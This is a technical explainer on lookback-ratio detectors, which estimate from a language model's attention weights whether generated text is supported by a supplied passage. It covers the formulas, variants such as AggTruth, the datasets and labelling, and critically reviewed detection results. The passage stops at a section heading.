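# Lookback-Ratio Detectors: Finding Unsupported Claims from a Language Model's Attention

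## Unsupported claims, attention weights and detection scores

A lookback-ratio detector is a small statistical classifier that uses a language model's internal attention weights to estimate whether the model's latest output is based on the source text in its input. Language models are often given such text, such as an article to summarise or documents fetched by a search step to help answer a question (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). Supplying the text reduces errors, but many remain. For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected 17,790 answers that six models from 2023 had written from supplied text, and hired annotators to mark every passage that the text did not support. The annotators found at least one unsupported passage in 43.1% of the answers. The rate ranged from about 14% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to about 66% for the small open model Mistral-7B.

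*Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first detector of this family, also called Lookback Lens. For each of the model's attention heads, the detector computes one number that compares the head's attention to the input with its attention to the model's own output so far. A logistic regression uses these numbers to estimate the probability that a span of the answer is supported.

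The *passage* is the supplied text that an answer should be based on. The *prompt* consists of the system instructions, passage and question, which the model receives before it starts writing. The *generated text* is what the model has written so far.

### Unsupported claims

*Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features* (Ogasa and Arase, 2025) reprints an example from the RAGTruth collection. The passage is a news item about national parks in the United States. According to the item, the National Park Service has 407 sites, most of them free all year. The 128 parks that charge a fee, including Yellowstone, will be free on Saturday and Sunday as part of National Park Week, from April 18 to April 26. Here are three possible answers.

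- **Supported:** The 128 parks that charge a fee will be free on Saturday and Sunday.
- **Contradicted:** The 128 parks that charge a fee will be free on April 18–19 and 25–26.
- **True but absent:** Yellowstone, a national park since 1872, will be free on Saturday and Sunday.

An *unsupported claim* is a statement in the answer that the passage contradicts or does not contain. Research papers usually call this a "contextual hallucination". The contradicted answer takes its dates from a real model summary, which lists four free days when the passage has only two, so the annotators marked the dates. The year in the true-but-absent answer is correct, but it is also unsupported because readers can't learn it from the passage.

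A claim can be supported without repeating the passage's words. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) does not count a paraphrase as unsupported, or anything a reader can infer from the document. "279 sites are free all year" would therefore count as supported, because 407 minus 128 is 279. An answer can also take every number from the passage and still be wrong. One RAGTruth passage recommends weeks 20 to 32 of pregnancy for a 3D ultrasound and weeks 24 to 30 for the best pictures. A model's answer gave weeks 20 to 32 for the best pictures. Cases like this are hard to mark consistently. Two annotators working separately agreed on 91.8% of whole answers in RAGTruth, but on only 78.8% of the exact spans.

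Researchers disagree about how to treat claims that are true but absent from the document. Maynez and colleagues found no consensus in their field and favoured tolerating such claims because background knowledge can improve a summary. But over 90% of the material from outside the document in the summaries they examined was wrong, which gives some reason for caution. Niu and colleagues marked such claims as unsupported because models often get detailed facts wrong and their stored knowledge goes out of date. They also tagged the possibly true ones separately so that others could leave them out. Chuang and colleagues' labelling instructions treat any information missing from the document as false. Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) describe the target of *AggTruth*, a later attention-based detector, more narrowly as output that directly conflicts with the passage.

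The choice affects a large share of cases because claims with no basis in the passage were much more common in RAGTruth than contradictions. A working detector trained on strict labels will flag the year 1872.

An unsupported claim is also different from an error that a model makes with no passage at all. If someone asks when Yellowstone became a national park and the model replies 1890, the mistake lies in what the model retained from training, and the answer can only be checked against the facts. When the model is given a passage, its claims are checked against the passage instead. A claim can then be true but unsupported, like the year 1872, or supported but false, like an answer that repeats a misprint in the news item. A detector of unsupported claims should not flag the repeated misprint.

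### Tokens, layers and attention heads

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers or close relatives. A transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, at each token position and passes these vectors through a stack of *layers*, each of which adds something to them. The model uses the final vector at the last position to compute probabilities for the next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

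Each layer contains several *attention heads*, which work in parallel. Llama-2-7B-chat, the Meta model on which Chuang and colleagues built their detector, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in total. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe what a head does at one step: it reads from the vectors at the current and earlier positions, gathers information from some of them, and writes the result into the vector at the current position. In detail:

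1. The head computes a *query* from the current position's vector, and a *key* and a *value* from the vector at each position up to and including the current one. The key works like a label and the value holds the content.
2. It compares the query with each key. The result is a raw score for each position, higher where the two match better.
3. It turns the raw scores into *attention weights*, which are all positive and sum to one.
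4. It averages the values using these weights, transforms the average, and adds it to the current position's vector.

The weight on position $i$, where $q$ is the query, $k_i$ the key at that position and $d$ the length of both, is

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

With only three positions and raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

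Now suppose that the model has written "free on April 18–19 and" and is about to write "25". If head 13 in layer 30 puts 0.2 of its weight on the passage word *Sunday*, the value from that word's position makes up a fifth of the head's weighted average at this step. The other 0.8 is spread over the rest of the prompt and the generated text. If the word takes up two tokens, their weights are added. A weight of 0.2 is large, since an even spread over 1,000 tokens would put 0.001 on each. The same head may put its weight on other words when the model writes the next token. An answer of 100 tokens to a prompt of 500 produces more than 50 million such weights in Llama-2-7B-chat, so any practical detector has to condense them.

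Attention is the only operation in a standard transformer that carries information from one token position to another, as Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Sightline*. The small feedforward network in each layer works on each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls moving information the "fundamental action" of attention heads and points out that a transformer with no layers could predict the next token only from the present one. Any influence the passage has on the answer must therefore travel through attention weights, either directly or through positions in between. Some hybrid models are an exception because they replace part of their attention with state-space layers, which also carry information across positions. A large weight doesn't prove influence, though, since a head can attend heavily to text without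 the output depending on it.

### Logistic regression

A detector has to turn many numbers, one per head, into a single verdict. Lookback detectors use *logistic regression*, one of the simplest classifiers there is. It multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient, adds the products and a constant, and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$p = \sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

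Suppose a toy detector has two heads, with coefficients of 4 and −3, and a constant of −0.5. For a span (the run of generated tokens under judgement) with inputs 0.8 and 0.3, the total is 3.2 − 0.9 − 0.5 = 1.8, and the probability of support is 0.86. For a span with inputs 0.4 and 0.6, the total is −0.7 and the probability is 0.33. Training finds the coefficients that best fit a set of labelled spans, usually with a penalty that keeps the coefficients small.

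The classifier is linear, so each head adds to the total or subtracts from it independently of the others. It cannot express a rule such as "this head matters only when that one is low", but it trains quickly on modest amounts of data, and its coefficients show which heads push the verdict in which direction. The choice of which class to label 1 is a convention. Chuang and colleagues assign 1 to supported spans and Matys and colleagues assign it to unsupported ones, so a positive coefficient in one paper corresponds to a negative one in the other.

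### AUROC, precision, recall and F1

Suppose a detector scores six spans for support. The four supported spans receive 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the two unsupported spans receive 0.5 and 0.2.

*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector ranks a random supported span above a random unsupported one. This example has eight pairs of a supported and an unsupported span. The detector ranks seven correctly and misses the one where the supported span scores 0.4 and the unsupported span scores 0.5, so its AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Some papers multiply AUROC by 100 and would report this as 87.5.

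AUROC needs no decision about which scores should trigger a warning. The other three measures do. *Precision* is the share of flagged spans that really are unsupported, *recall* is the share of unsupported spans that the detector flags, and *F1* combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays low if either one is low. The same six scores produce different results at different thresholds:

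| Flag spans scoring below | Scores flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.30 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Unlike AUROC, precision and F1 also depend on how common unsupported claims are. A detector that catches 80% of unsupported spans and wrongly flags 20% of supported ones has a precision of 0.80 if half of all spans are unsupported. If only one span in twenty is unsupported, its precision drops to 0.17, and most of its warnings are false alarms.

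A high F1 score can therefore mean very little. Niu and colleagues asked GPT-4-turbo to judge whether answers in their test set contained unsupported claims. On the portion where models had described businesses from structured data, it reached a precision of 64.3%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 78.3%. By Ogasa and Arase's counts, 579 of the 900 test answers in that portion (64.3%) contain an unsupported claim, so flagging every answer would have given the same three scores.

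Detection scores also depend on the unit being judged, so scores for answers, spans and single tokens are not comparable. Over the whole test set, GPT-4-turbo's F1 was 63.4% for entire answers but 28.3% when it had to identify which characters were unsupported.

### Datasets

Most of the evidence on lookback detectors comes from five datasets. Four contain articles or questions with reference summaries or answers, but no labels for a language model's responses. Researchers run a model on these four and then have a stronger model, typically OpenAI's GPT-4o, mark the unsupported spans in the responses. The fifth, RAGTruth, comes with unsupported spans already marked by people.

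- **CNN/DM:** news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with story highlights as summaries.
- **XSum:** 226,711 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary by the journalist who wrote it.
- **Natural Questions:** questions with source documents; Chuang and colleagues supplied three per question, only one of which held the answer.
- **HotPotQA:** questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles.
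- **RAGTruth:** answers by six models to 2,965 question-answering, business-description and news-summary tasks, with unsupported spans marked by hand.

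## How the lookback ratio is computed

For a 100-token answer from Llama-2-7B-chat, a lookback detector reduces millions of attention weights to 102,400 ratios, one for each attention head at each generated token.

Suppose the prompt has $N$ tokens and the model is about to write token $t$ of its answer, so it has already written $t-1$. Each head has a weight $a_i$ on every token so far. Chuang and colleagues first compute the head's average weight per prompt token and its average weight per generated token:

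$$\bar a_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i, \qquad \bar a_{\text{gen}} = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{j=N+1}^{N+t-1} a_j.$$

The *lookback ratio* is the first average divided by the sum of the two:

$$R = \frac{\bar a_{\text{prompt}}}{\bar a_{\text{prompt}} + \bar a_{\text{gen}}}.$$

Dividing by the sum of the two averages keeps the ratio between 0 and 1. A ratio above 0.5 means that the average prompt token receives more attention than the average generated token.

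For example, if a prompt has four tokens with attention weights 0.10, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.10, and the two tokens generated so far have weights 0.20 and 0.10, the averages are 0.175 and 0.15. The lookback ratio is then 0.175/(0.175 + 0.15), or about 0.54. The detector computes this ratio for every head and lists the results in a fixed order, from the first head of the first layer to the last head of the last layer, because each coefficient in the logistic regression belongs to one head.

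### The ratio and the attention share

In that example, the head puts 0.70 of its weight on the prompt, but the lookback ratio is 0.54. The 0.70 is the prompt's *attention share*, the total weight on a stretch of text, not averaged over its tokens. The two numbers can differ much more at realistic lengths, because a prompt usually has far more tokens than the answer.

Suppose a head puts 0.60 of its attention weight on a 900-token prompt and the other 0.40 on 30 generated tokens. The average prompt token receives 0.00067 and the average generated token receives 0.0133, twenty times as much. The lookback ratio is 1/21, or about 0.048, even though most of the weight is on the prompt. If the answer grows to 120 tokens and the split stays at 0.60 to 0.40, the average generated token receives only five times as much as the average prompt token, and the ratio rises to 1/6, or about 0.167.

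Writing $s$ for the prompt's share and $G$ for the number of generated tokens gives the general relation:

$$R = \frac{sG}{sG + (1-s)N}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{R}{1-R} = \frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{G}{N}.$$

In the second form, the odds of the ratio equal the odds of the share multiplied by the answer length divided by the prompt length. If the share stays fixed, a longer answer raises the ratio and a longer prompt lowers it. Doubling the prompt to 1,800 tokens in the 30-token case would cut the ratio from 0.048 to 0.024.

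With uniform attention, a head instead gives every token the same weight, so both averages are equal and the ratio is 0.5 at any length. The prompt's share of attention still falls steadily as the answer grows. The table shows both cases for a prompt of 900 tokens.

| Generated tokens | Ratio if the prompt's share stays at 0.60 | Prompt's share if attention is uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.999 |
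| 30 | 0.048 | 0.968 |
| 120 | 0.167 | 0.882 |
| 600 | 0.500 | 0.600 |

Averaging per token removes the effect of length only for heads whose average weights on prompt tokens and generated tokens stay in fixed proportion. If the average prompt token always gets three times the weight of the average generated token, the lookback ratio is 0.75 however long the answer becomes. But if a head always gives the prompt the same total weight, its lookback ratio rises as the answer grows. Experiments would be needed to tell whether this drift misleads trained detectors.

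### What counts as the prompt

Chuang and colleagues call the first average the attention to the "context". Their formula numbers the generated tokens starting at position $N+1$, immediately after the context, so the context must include everything before the answer, not just the passage. Matys and colleagues read it this way and note that it includes the system prompt and the question. Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) make the same observation in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*.

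Suppose the 900 prompt tokens include 40 of system text, 820 of passage and 40 of question. One head puts 0.60 of its weight on the passage and 0.40 on the 30 generated tokens. Another puts 0.60 on the question and 0.40 on the generated tokens. Both have a lookback ratio of 0.048, although only the first attends to the passage, which the answer should be based on.

Matys and colleagues argue that including the whole prompt may make the detector less robust to changes in the input. Geissler and colleagues leave out the system text and the question because they think these should not matter when judging factuality. However, one reason to keep the question is that, when it follows the passage, information from the passage can reach the answer through the question's positions. Counting only direct attention to the passage would miss this route.

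The first token of the prompt causes a separate problem. A head's weights must sum to one even when no token is useful, and in many models the excess weight goes to the first token, which researchers call an *attention sink*. In chat models this token is usually a start-of-text marker with no content from the passage, but the lookback formula treats it like any other prompt token.

Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention weight on the first of 900 prompt tokens and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over all 930 tokens, including 30 generated ones. Its ratio is 0.91, which looks like strong attention to the supplied text. The ratio would be the same if the 0.9 were on a sentence in the passage instead, because the total weight on the prompt would not change. With the 0.9 on the first token, leaving that token out of the calculation would lower the ratio to 0.5.

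Training the classifier may reduce this problem. A head that always puts most of its weight on the first token has nearly the same ratio in supported and unsupported spans, so it gives the classifier little information. More is lost with heads that switch between the first token and the passage, because the switch could be informative and the ratio doesn't reflect it.

### The first generated token

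When the model is about to write the first token of its answer, there is no generated text, so the average weight per generated token is zero divided by zero. Anyone who implements the formula has to choose a value for this average. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on attention-based monitors that work across models, sets it to zero. Every head's ratio at the first token is then always exactly 1, whatever the head attends to.

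The ratio drops sharply at the second generated token. If a head puts 0.05 of its weight on the only generated token so far and 0.95 on 900 prompt tokens, its ratio is about 0.02. If the same 0.05 were spread over 30 generated tokens later in the answer, the ratio would be 0.39, even though the head divides its weight between prompt and answer in the same way.

The head computes its query from the single generated token's position, so the 0.05 is the attention weight from that position to itself. Ratios near the start of an answer depend heavily on this one weight. Averaging over several tokens reduces the resulting variation but doesn't remove it, and a span that begins at the first token includes one ratio that is 1 by convention.

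### Which step describes a token

The model computes its attention weights for step $t$ before it picks token $t$. The query comes from the previous token's position, as Bar-Shalom and colleagues make explicit when they restate the formula. Chuang and colleagues point out that all candidates for the next token therefore share the same attention pattern. For example, if the model has written "free on April 18–19 and" and may continue with either "25" or "Sunday", all 1,024 ratios at this step are the same for both, although one leads to a contradicted claim.

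Matys and colleagues therefore propose describing token $t$ with the attention weights from step $t+1$, when the token is part of the input and its own vector supplies the query. They hypothesize that without this shift, each token carries the features of its predecessor.

The case for using weights computed after a token is chosen is strongest when the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. Chance can then decide whether the next word is supported, and weights computed before the choice can't reflect which token was picked. With greedy decoding, the model always takes the most probable token, so the computation at step $t$ determines the choice. Chuang and colleagues and Matys and colleagues both used greedy decoding, so the earlier weights can still be informative in their data.

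There is also an argument for the original alignment if the aim is to know whether the model used the passage when it chose a word, because the relevant weights are those that fed into that choice. At step $t+1$, the heads are gathering information for the following word.

The difference is larger for shorter spans. Moving one step later replaces one of the eight sets of ratios in an eight-token window, but it replaces the only set for a single-token span, such as a year or another short number. The later alignment also avoids the undefined ratio at the start of the answer, because the first token's ratios come from step 2, when one generated token already exists. The last token needs the attention weights from one further step, so if the answer stops at a length limit, the system has to run the model once more to get them.

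### AggTruth: measures of attention to the passage

Matys and colleagues built AggTruth on the idea that attention to the passage alone may be enough. The simplest of its four versions adds up a head's weights on the $C$ passage tokens:

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{C} a_i.$$

The passage sum is the share of a head's attention that falls on the passage. It is 0.60 for the head that attends to the passage and 0 for the head that attends to the question. It leaves out the attention sink as long as the passage doesn't open the prompt. The head with 0.9 of its weight on the first token has a passage sum of 0.09, but if the passage opened the prompt, the sum would include that 0.9 and rise to 0.99.

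The sum has no correction for length, so it tends to fall as the answer grows and attention spreads over more tokens. To address this, Matys and colleagues propose one more input for the classifier, the passage's percentage of all tokens at that step:

$$P_t = \frac{C}{N+t-1}.$$

An 820-token passage in a 900-token prompt makes up 88% of all tokens so far once the model has generated 30 tokens, and 80% once it has generated 120. A head with uniform attention would put the same share of its attention on the passage.

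One such number can serve all the heads at once. If head $h$ has coefficient $w_h$ and passage sum $S_h$, and the classifier learns a coefficient of $-\sum_h w_h$ for the percentage, the total becomes

$$\sum_h w_h S_h - P_t\sum_h w_h = \sum_h w_h\,(S_h - P_t).$$

Each head then contributes to the classifier's score in proportion to how much its summed attention on the passage exceeds what uniform attention would give. A linear model such as logistic regression can learn this subtraction, but it can't learn to divide by the number of tokens, which the lookback ratio does before classification. The extra input therefore corrects for the steady dilution of attention but doesn't reproduce the ratio.

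The other three versions measure how a head's attention is spread over the passage. *CosSim* compares the head's list of passage weights, $\mathbf a_h$, with the lists of the other $H-1$ heads in its layer:

$$\text{CosSim}_h = \frac{1}{H-1}\sum_{h'\neq h}\frac{\mathbf a_h\cdot\mathbf a_{h'}}{\lVert\mathbf a_h\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf a_{h'}\rVert}.$$

The result is close to 1 when all heads attend to the same words in similar proportions. Matys and colleagues expect heads to become more alike when the model writes unreliable content, because it then has no clear focus.

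The remaining two treat the weights as probabilities. Passage weights sum to less than one, so Matys and colleagues append one entry that holds the rest of the head's weight. Rescaling the passage weights would also make them sum to one, but it would hide how much attention the passage received. *Entropy* measures how widely the weights are spread:

$$\text{Entropy}_h = -\sum_i a_i\log_2 a_i.$$

Two heads can have the same passage sum but different entropies. A head that puts 0.60 on one passage token has an entropy of about 0.97, while a head that spreads 0.60 evenly over 100 passage tokens has an entropy of about 4.96.

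*JS-Div* measures how far a head departs from its layer. It takes the average weights of all heads in the layer, $b_i$, and computes the Jensen–Shannon distance between the head's weights and this average:

$$\text{JS-Div}_h = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\sum_i\left(a_i\ln\frac{a_i}{m_i} + b_i\ln\frac{b_i}{m_i}\right)}, \qquad m_i = \frac{a_i+b_i}{2}.$$

The distance is zero when the head matches the average exactly. The reasoning is that unsupported output is an outlier, and the stability of these distributions across layers may reveal it.

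### A ratio for each retrieved chunk

A retrieval system usually supplies several pieces of text, called chunks, and only some of them may be relevant. A single ratio for the whole prompt shows nothing about which chunk a head attends to. Geissler and colleagues compute a separate ratio for each chunk $c$, where $K$ is the maximum number of chunks:

$$R(c) = \frac{K\,\bar a_c}{\bar a_{\text{chunks}} + \bar a_{\text{gen}}}.$$

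Here $\bar a_c$ is the head's average weight per token in that chunk, and $\bar a_{\text{chunks}}$ is its average weight per token across all the chunks, excluding the system text and question. They then average each ratio over the whole answer, so the classifier makes one prediction per answer.

The paper gives the range of these ratios as 0 to 1, but the printed formula can produce values above 1. Under uniform attention, all three averages are equal and each ratio is $K/2$, which is 5 for the ten chunks used in the experiments. If chunks have equal length, dividing by $K$ instead of multiplying would keep the values in range, and the chunk ratios would add up to the ratio for all chunks together.

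The slip, if it is one, probably has no effect on the classifier, because Geissler and colleagues rescale each answer's ratios to run from 0 to 1 before training, which cancels any constant factor. But the rescaling also removes evidence of a general drop in attention to the passage. If every ratio in one answer is half the corresponding ratio in another, the classifier receives identical inputs for both.

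Chunk ratios also make the input much larger. With ten chunks, a model with 1,024 heads produces 10,240 ratios per answer. The system first filters out chunks that seem unlikely to come from the right source, and uses zeros for missing chunks. A zero can therefore mean that a chunk was absent, while a value near zero can mean that the head gave it almost no attention.

### Several segments and fewer heads

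Mi, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Consistency as a Bridge*, divide the text into more than two parts. They work on factual questions without a passage, and their four segments are the instruction, the question, the short cue that starts the answer, and the generated text. For each head they compute the average weight per token in every segment and divide by the sum of these averages:

$$R_s = \frac{\bar a_s}{\sum_{s'}\bar a_{s'}}.$$

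This is the lookback ratio when there are two segments, the prompt and the generated text. With four segments, the classifier can use different coefficients for attention to the question and attention to the instruction.

The same calculation could treat the passage in a retrieval system as its own segment, but the ratio would then depend heavily on segment length, because averaging attention per token favours short segments. In the 900-token prompt, a head with 0.60 of its weight on the 40-token question would have a question ratio of 0.53, while a head with 0.60 on the 820-token passage would have a passage ratio of only 0.05.

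More segments also mean more inputs. With four segments, the 5,120 heads of Llama-3.1-70B produce 20,480 numbers. To reduce these, Mi and colleagues measure how differently each head behaves in correct and incorrect answers from the training data. They use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. They keep the heads with the highest divergence, adding them in order until they account for 85% of the total.

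The selection is meant to remove redundancy, and Mi and colleagues report that it preserves the detector's performance. But it scores each head separately, so it removes weak heads and can keep strong ones that duplicate each other. Duplication is a concern because Matys and colleagues found heads so strongly correlated that they gave up on selecting heads by their correlation with one another.

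## From ratios to a verdict on a span of text

Lookback Lens has 1,024 ratios for every token that Llama-2-7B-chat generates, but it gives one verdict per span. It therefore averages each head's ratios over the tokens of the span, so that a span of any length becomes one list of 1,024 numbers, and feeds that list to the logistic regression. If $\mathbf v_1, \dots, \mathbf v_T$ are the lists of ratios for the $T$ tokens of the span, and $\mathbf w$ is the list of coefficients, then

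$$\bar{\mathbf v} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf v_t, \qquad P(\text{supported}) = \sigma(\mathbf w\cdot\bar{\mathbf v} + b).$$

For example, a toy model might have two heads, coefficients of 3 and −2, and a constant of −1. If the heads' average ratios over a span are 0.8 and 0.2, the total is 2.4 − 0.4 − 1 = 1.0, and the probability of support is 0.73. If the ratios over another span are 0.3 and 0.5, the total is 0.9 − 1.0 − 1 = −1.1, and the probability is 0.25.

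The head with coefficient 3 is a *positive head*, because a higher value of its lookback ratio pushes the verdict towards "supported". The head with coefficient −2 is a *negative head*, because a higher value of its ratio pushes the verdict towards "unsupported". The real detector has many heads of both kinds, so it doesn't simply flag text that the model wrote with little attention to the prompt.

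Because the classifier is linear, averaging the ratios first gives the same total as scoring each token separately and averaging the scores:

$$\mathbf w\cdot\bar{\mathbf v} + b = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf v_t + b\right).$$

A single bad token therefore counts for less in a longer span. Suppose seven tokens have the ratios 0.8 and 0.2 and an eighth has 0.3 and 0.5. The average total is 0.74 and the probability of support is 0.68, slightly below the 0.73 for a span with no bad token. A detector can instead classify each token individually. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset for detecting errors in answers that models base on the output of software tools, includes classifiers of both types.

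Chuang and colleagues fitted the classifier with logistic regression in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, using the default settings except for the iteration limit. The classifier has 1,025 parameters, so an ordinary processor can train it. Most of the computation goes into running the language model to get the attention weights. Chuang and colleagues published their ratios and labels so that others can skip this step.

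### The answers and their labels

The training data had to contain both supported and unsupported text. Chuang and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B-chat to summarise 1,000 CNN/DM articles and answer 2,655 Natural Questions, with a limit of 256 tokens per response. They told the model to be correct and did not prompt it to make mistakes. Each question came with three documents, and the middle one contained the answer. They used only three because they wanted to study unsupported claims, not the model's trouble with long inputs.

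Chuang and colleagues considered using an existing collection, HaluEval, but decided against it. It pairs wrong answers that GPT-3.5 was prompted to write with correct answers that people had checked, so a classifier trained on it could learn to recognise who wrote a text rather than whether the text is supported. They also argued that attention weights are more meaningful when the model processes its own output than when it processes text from another source.

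The first reason is stronger. If GPT-3.5's wrong answers differ from the correct ones in style or length, a detector can score well on HaluEval and fail elsewhere. Using one model's natural mistakes removes that shortcut, although supported and unsupported stretches of the same model's text can still differ in ways unrelated to support.

GPT-4o then labelled the responses. For each one, it received the source document, the reference summary or list of accepted answers, and Llama's response. It had to decide, without using outside knowledge, whether the response could be inferred directly from the document. It then had to write an explanation, followed by a verdict of true or false and, if the verdict was false, a list of the exact phrases at fault. The labelling cost about $12 for the summaries and $16 for the answers.

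| Dataset | Responses | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM (summaries) | 1,000 | 49.6% |
| Natural Questions (answers) | 2,655 | 67.8% |

One faulty phrase is enough to make a whole response count as false, so much of the text in the 504 or so summaries that failed is probably supported. The detector therefore needs the faulty phrases as well as the verdicts on whole responses.

Chuang and colleagues had people check samples of GPT-4o's verdicts. For summaries, two workers from Amazon's crowdsourcing site, Mechanical Turk, and one of the authors or their colleagues reviewed each of 70 XSum examples. A majority of the three agreed with GPT-4o in 68 cases (97.1%). For Natural Questions, three Mechanical Turk workers reviewed each of 50 examples, and a majority agreed with GPT-4o in 47 (94%).

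These checks support the true-or-false verdicts, with some reservations. The reviewers of the summaries saw GPT-4o's judgement before giving their own, which makes agreement more likely. The samples are also small, so the 95% confidence interval for 47 out of 50 is about 84% to 98%. XSum summaries are single sentences, while the summaries in the training data came from CNN/DM and are longer, which leaves more room for a missed error.

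A larger problem is that the detector learns from where each error begins and ends, but the reviewers judged only whether GPT-4o's verdict was right. In RAGTruth, two human annotators agreed much less often about exact spans than about whole answers, so 97% agreement on verdicts is weak evidence that the marked phrases are accurate.

### Marked spans and sliding windows

After GPT-4o lists the unsupported phrases, there are two ways to cut the responses into training examples. The first uses *marked spans*, which Chuang and colleagues call predefined spans. Each listed phrase is an unsupported example. The supported examples are the text before the first listed phrase, the text after the last one, and the whole of any response with no errors.

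For example, if GPT-4o marks "a national park since 1872" as unsupported in the answer "Yellowstone, a national park since 1872, will be free on Saturday and Sunday", the answer yields one unsupported span and two supported ones, "Yellowstone," and "will be free on Saturday and Sunday". If a response has two marked phrases, the text between them is left out of both classes.

If the labels are right, every marked span is entirely supported or entirely unsupported. This makes the experiment clean but unrealistic, because a detector in use has no annotator to mark the suspicious phrases. The way the spans are cut could also help the classifier in unintended ways, for example through their length, since an unsupported span is usually a short phrase and a supported one can be an entire answer.

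*Sliding windows* don't need the boundaries at test time. Chuang and colleagues took every run of eight consecutive tokens in a response and labelled it unsupported if it overlapped a marked phrase at all. Suppose the Yellowstone answer has 20 tokens and the marked phrase covers tokens 4 to 9. Nine of the 13 windows overlap the phrase, although it makes up less than a third of the answer. None of the nine is entirely unsupported, because the phrase is shorter than a window. The window from token 9 to token 16 contains one marked token, the year or part of it, and seven supported ones.

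That window is the toy case with one bad token in eight. It is labeled "unsupported", but its average ratios are close to those of a fully supported window. When a classifier is trained on windows, many of its examples are mixed like this, which weakens the contrast it has to learn. The same mixtures appear at test time.

### Detection results

Chuang and colleagues measured AUROC in two ways. For the *same-task* score, they split one dataset in half, trained on one half and tested on the other, then swapped the halves and averaged the two results. For the *transfer* score, they trained on question answering and tested on summarization, or the reverse.

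The table compares Lookback Lens with classifiers that use the model's *hidden states*, the vectors it computes at each token position. In Llama-2-7B-chat, each vector has 4,096 numbers, four times the number of lookback ratios. Scores are AUROC multiplied by 100. Of the three layers tested for hidden states, the table shows only layer 28 of 32.

| Detector | Trained on | Marked spans, same task | Marked spans, transfer | Windows, same task | Windows, transfer |
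|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | Answers | 91.2 | 85.3 | 87.1 | 66.1 |
| Lookback Lens | Summaries | 88.8 | 82.0 | 85.3 | 66.0 |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | Answers | 91.4 | 83.6 | 97.3 | 57.7 |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | Summaries | 83.3 | 84.7 | 95.2 | 58.8 |

Lookback Lens transfers well on marked spans, and scores 85.3 on summaries after training only on answers. On windows, its transfer scores are about 66. This drop of 16 to 19 points is far larger than any difference on marked spans between Lookback Lens and a detector that uses hidden states, so the choice of span affects the score more than the choice of input.

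On windows from the training task, the hidden-state classifiers are clearly better, scoring about 95 to 97 while Lookback Lens scores 85 to 87. On transfer they fall to between 56 and 59, while Lookback Lens keeps about 66. Chuang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the hidden-state classifier learns peculiarities of its training data. This is plausible, since hidden states carry a lot of information about the words and topic of a text, while a lookback ratio measures only how attention divides between prompt and answer.

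But overfitting normally shows up as a poor score on held-out data, and the layer 28 classifiers scored nearly as well on held-out windows (97.3 and 95.2) as on training windows (99.2 and 97.2). They can only have overfitted if the held-out windows resembled the training windows. Neighbouring windows share seven of their eight tokens, so if Chuang and colleagues assigned windows to the two halves one at a time, nearly identical windows from the same answer would end up in both. Keeping all the windows of an answer together would prevent this, but they don't say whether they did.

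Another of their results suggests that the overlap did matter. They trained a detector for the larger Llama-2-13B-chat on about 2,500 questions from the training portion of Natural Questions and tested it on the separate test questions, so no answer could appear in both sets. The AUROC was 93.3 on marked spans but only 63.7 on windows, compared with 91.2 and 87.1 for the 7B model in the split-half test.

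The two tests differ in other ways too. The model is larger, and the training questions came with documents from a different source. But if these differences explained the low window score, the marked-span score would probably have fallen too, and it rose slightly. The window scores of 85 to 87 therefore probably overestimate how well Lookback Lens would do on new answers to the same kind of question, and the hidden-state scores of 95 to 97 may be too high for the same reason.

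Chuang and colleagues also tested *entailment models*, which read two texts and estimate whether the second follows from the first. They used one from the company Vectara, whose training data ran to roughly 731,000 examples, and one that they trained themselves on the same labels as Lookback Lens. Lookback Lens beat both in every transfer comparison:

| Detector | Marked spans, summaries | Marked spans, answers | Windows, summaries | Windows, answers |
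|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 85.3 | 82.0 | 66.1 | 66.0 |
| Vectara's model | 76.6 | 58.6 | 57.1 | 61.8 |
| Their own entailment model | 55.1 | 71.0 | 53.0 | 64.9 |

The columns give the task used to test the detector. The smallest lead is about one point, on windows from answers. Part of the advantage may come from the test itself, because entailment models usually judge complete statements, and a fragment such as "since 1872, will be free on" can't be checked against the passage.

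### The "as effective" claim

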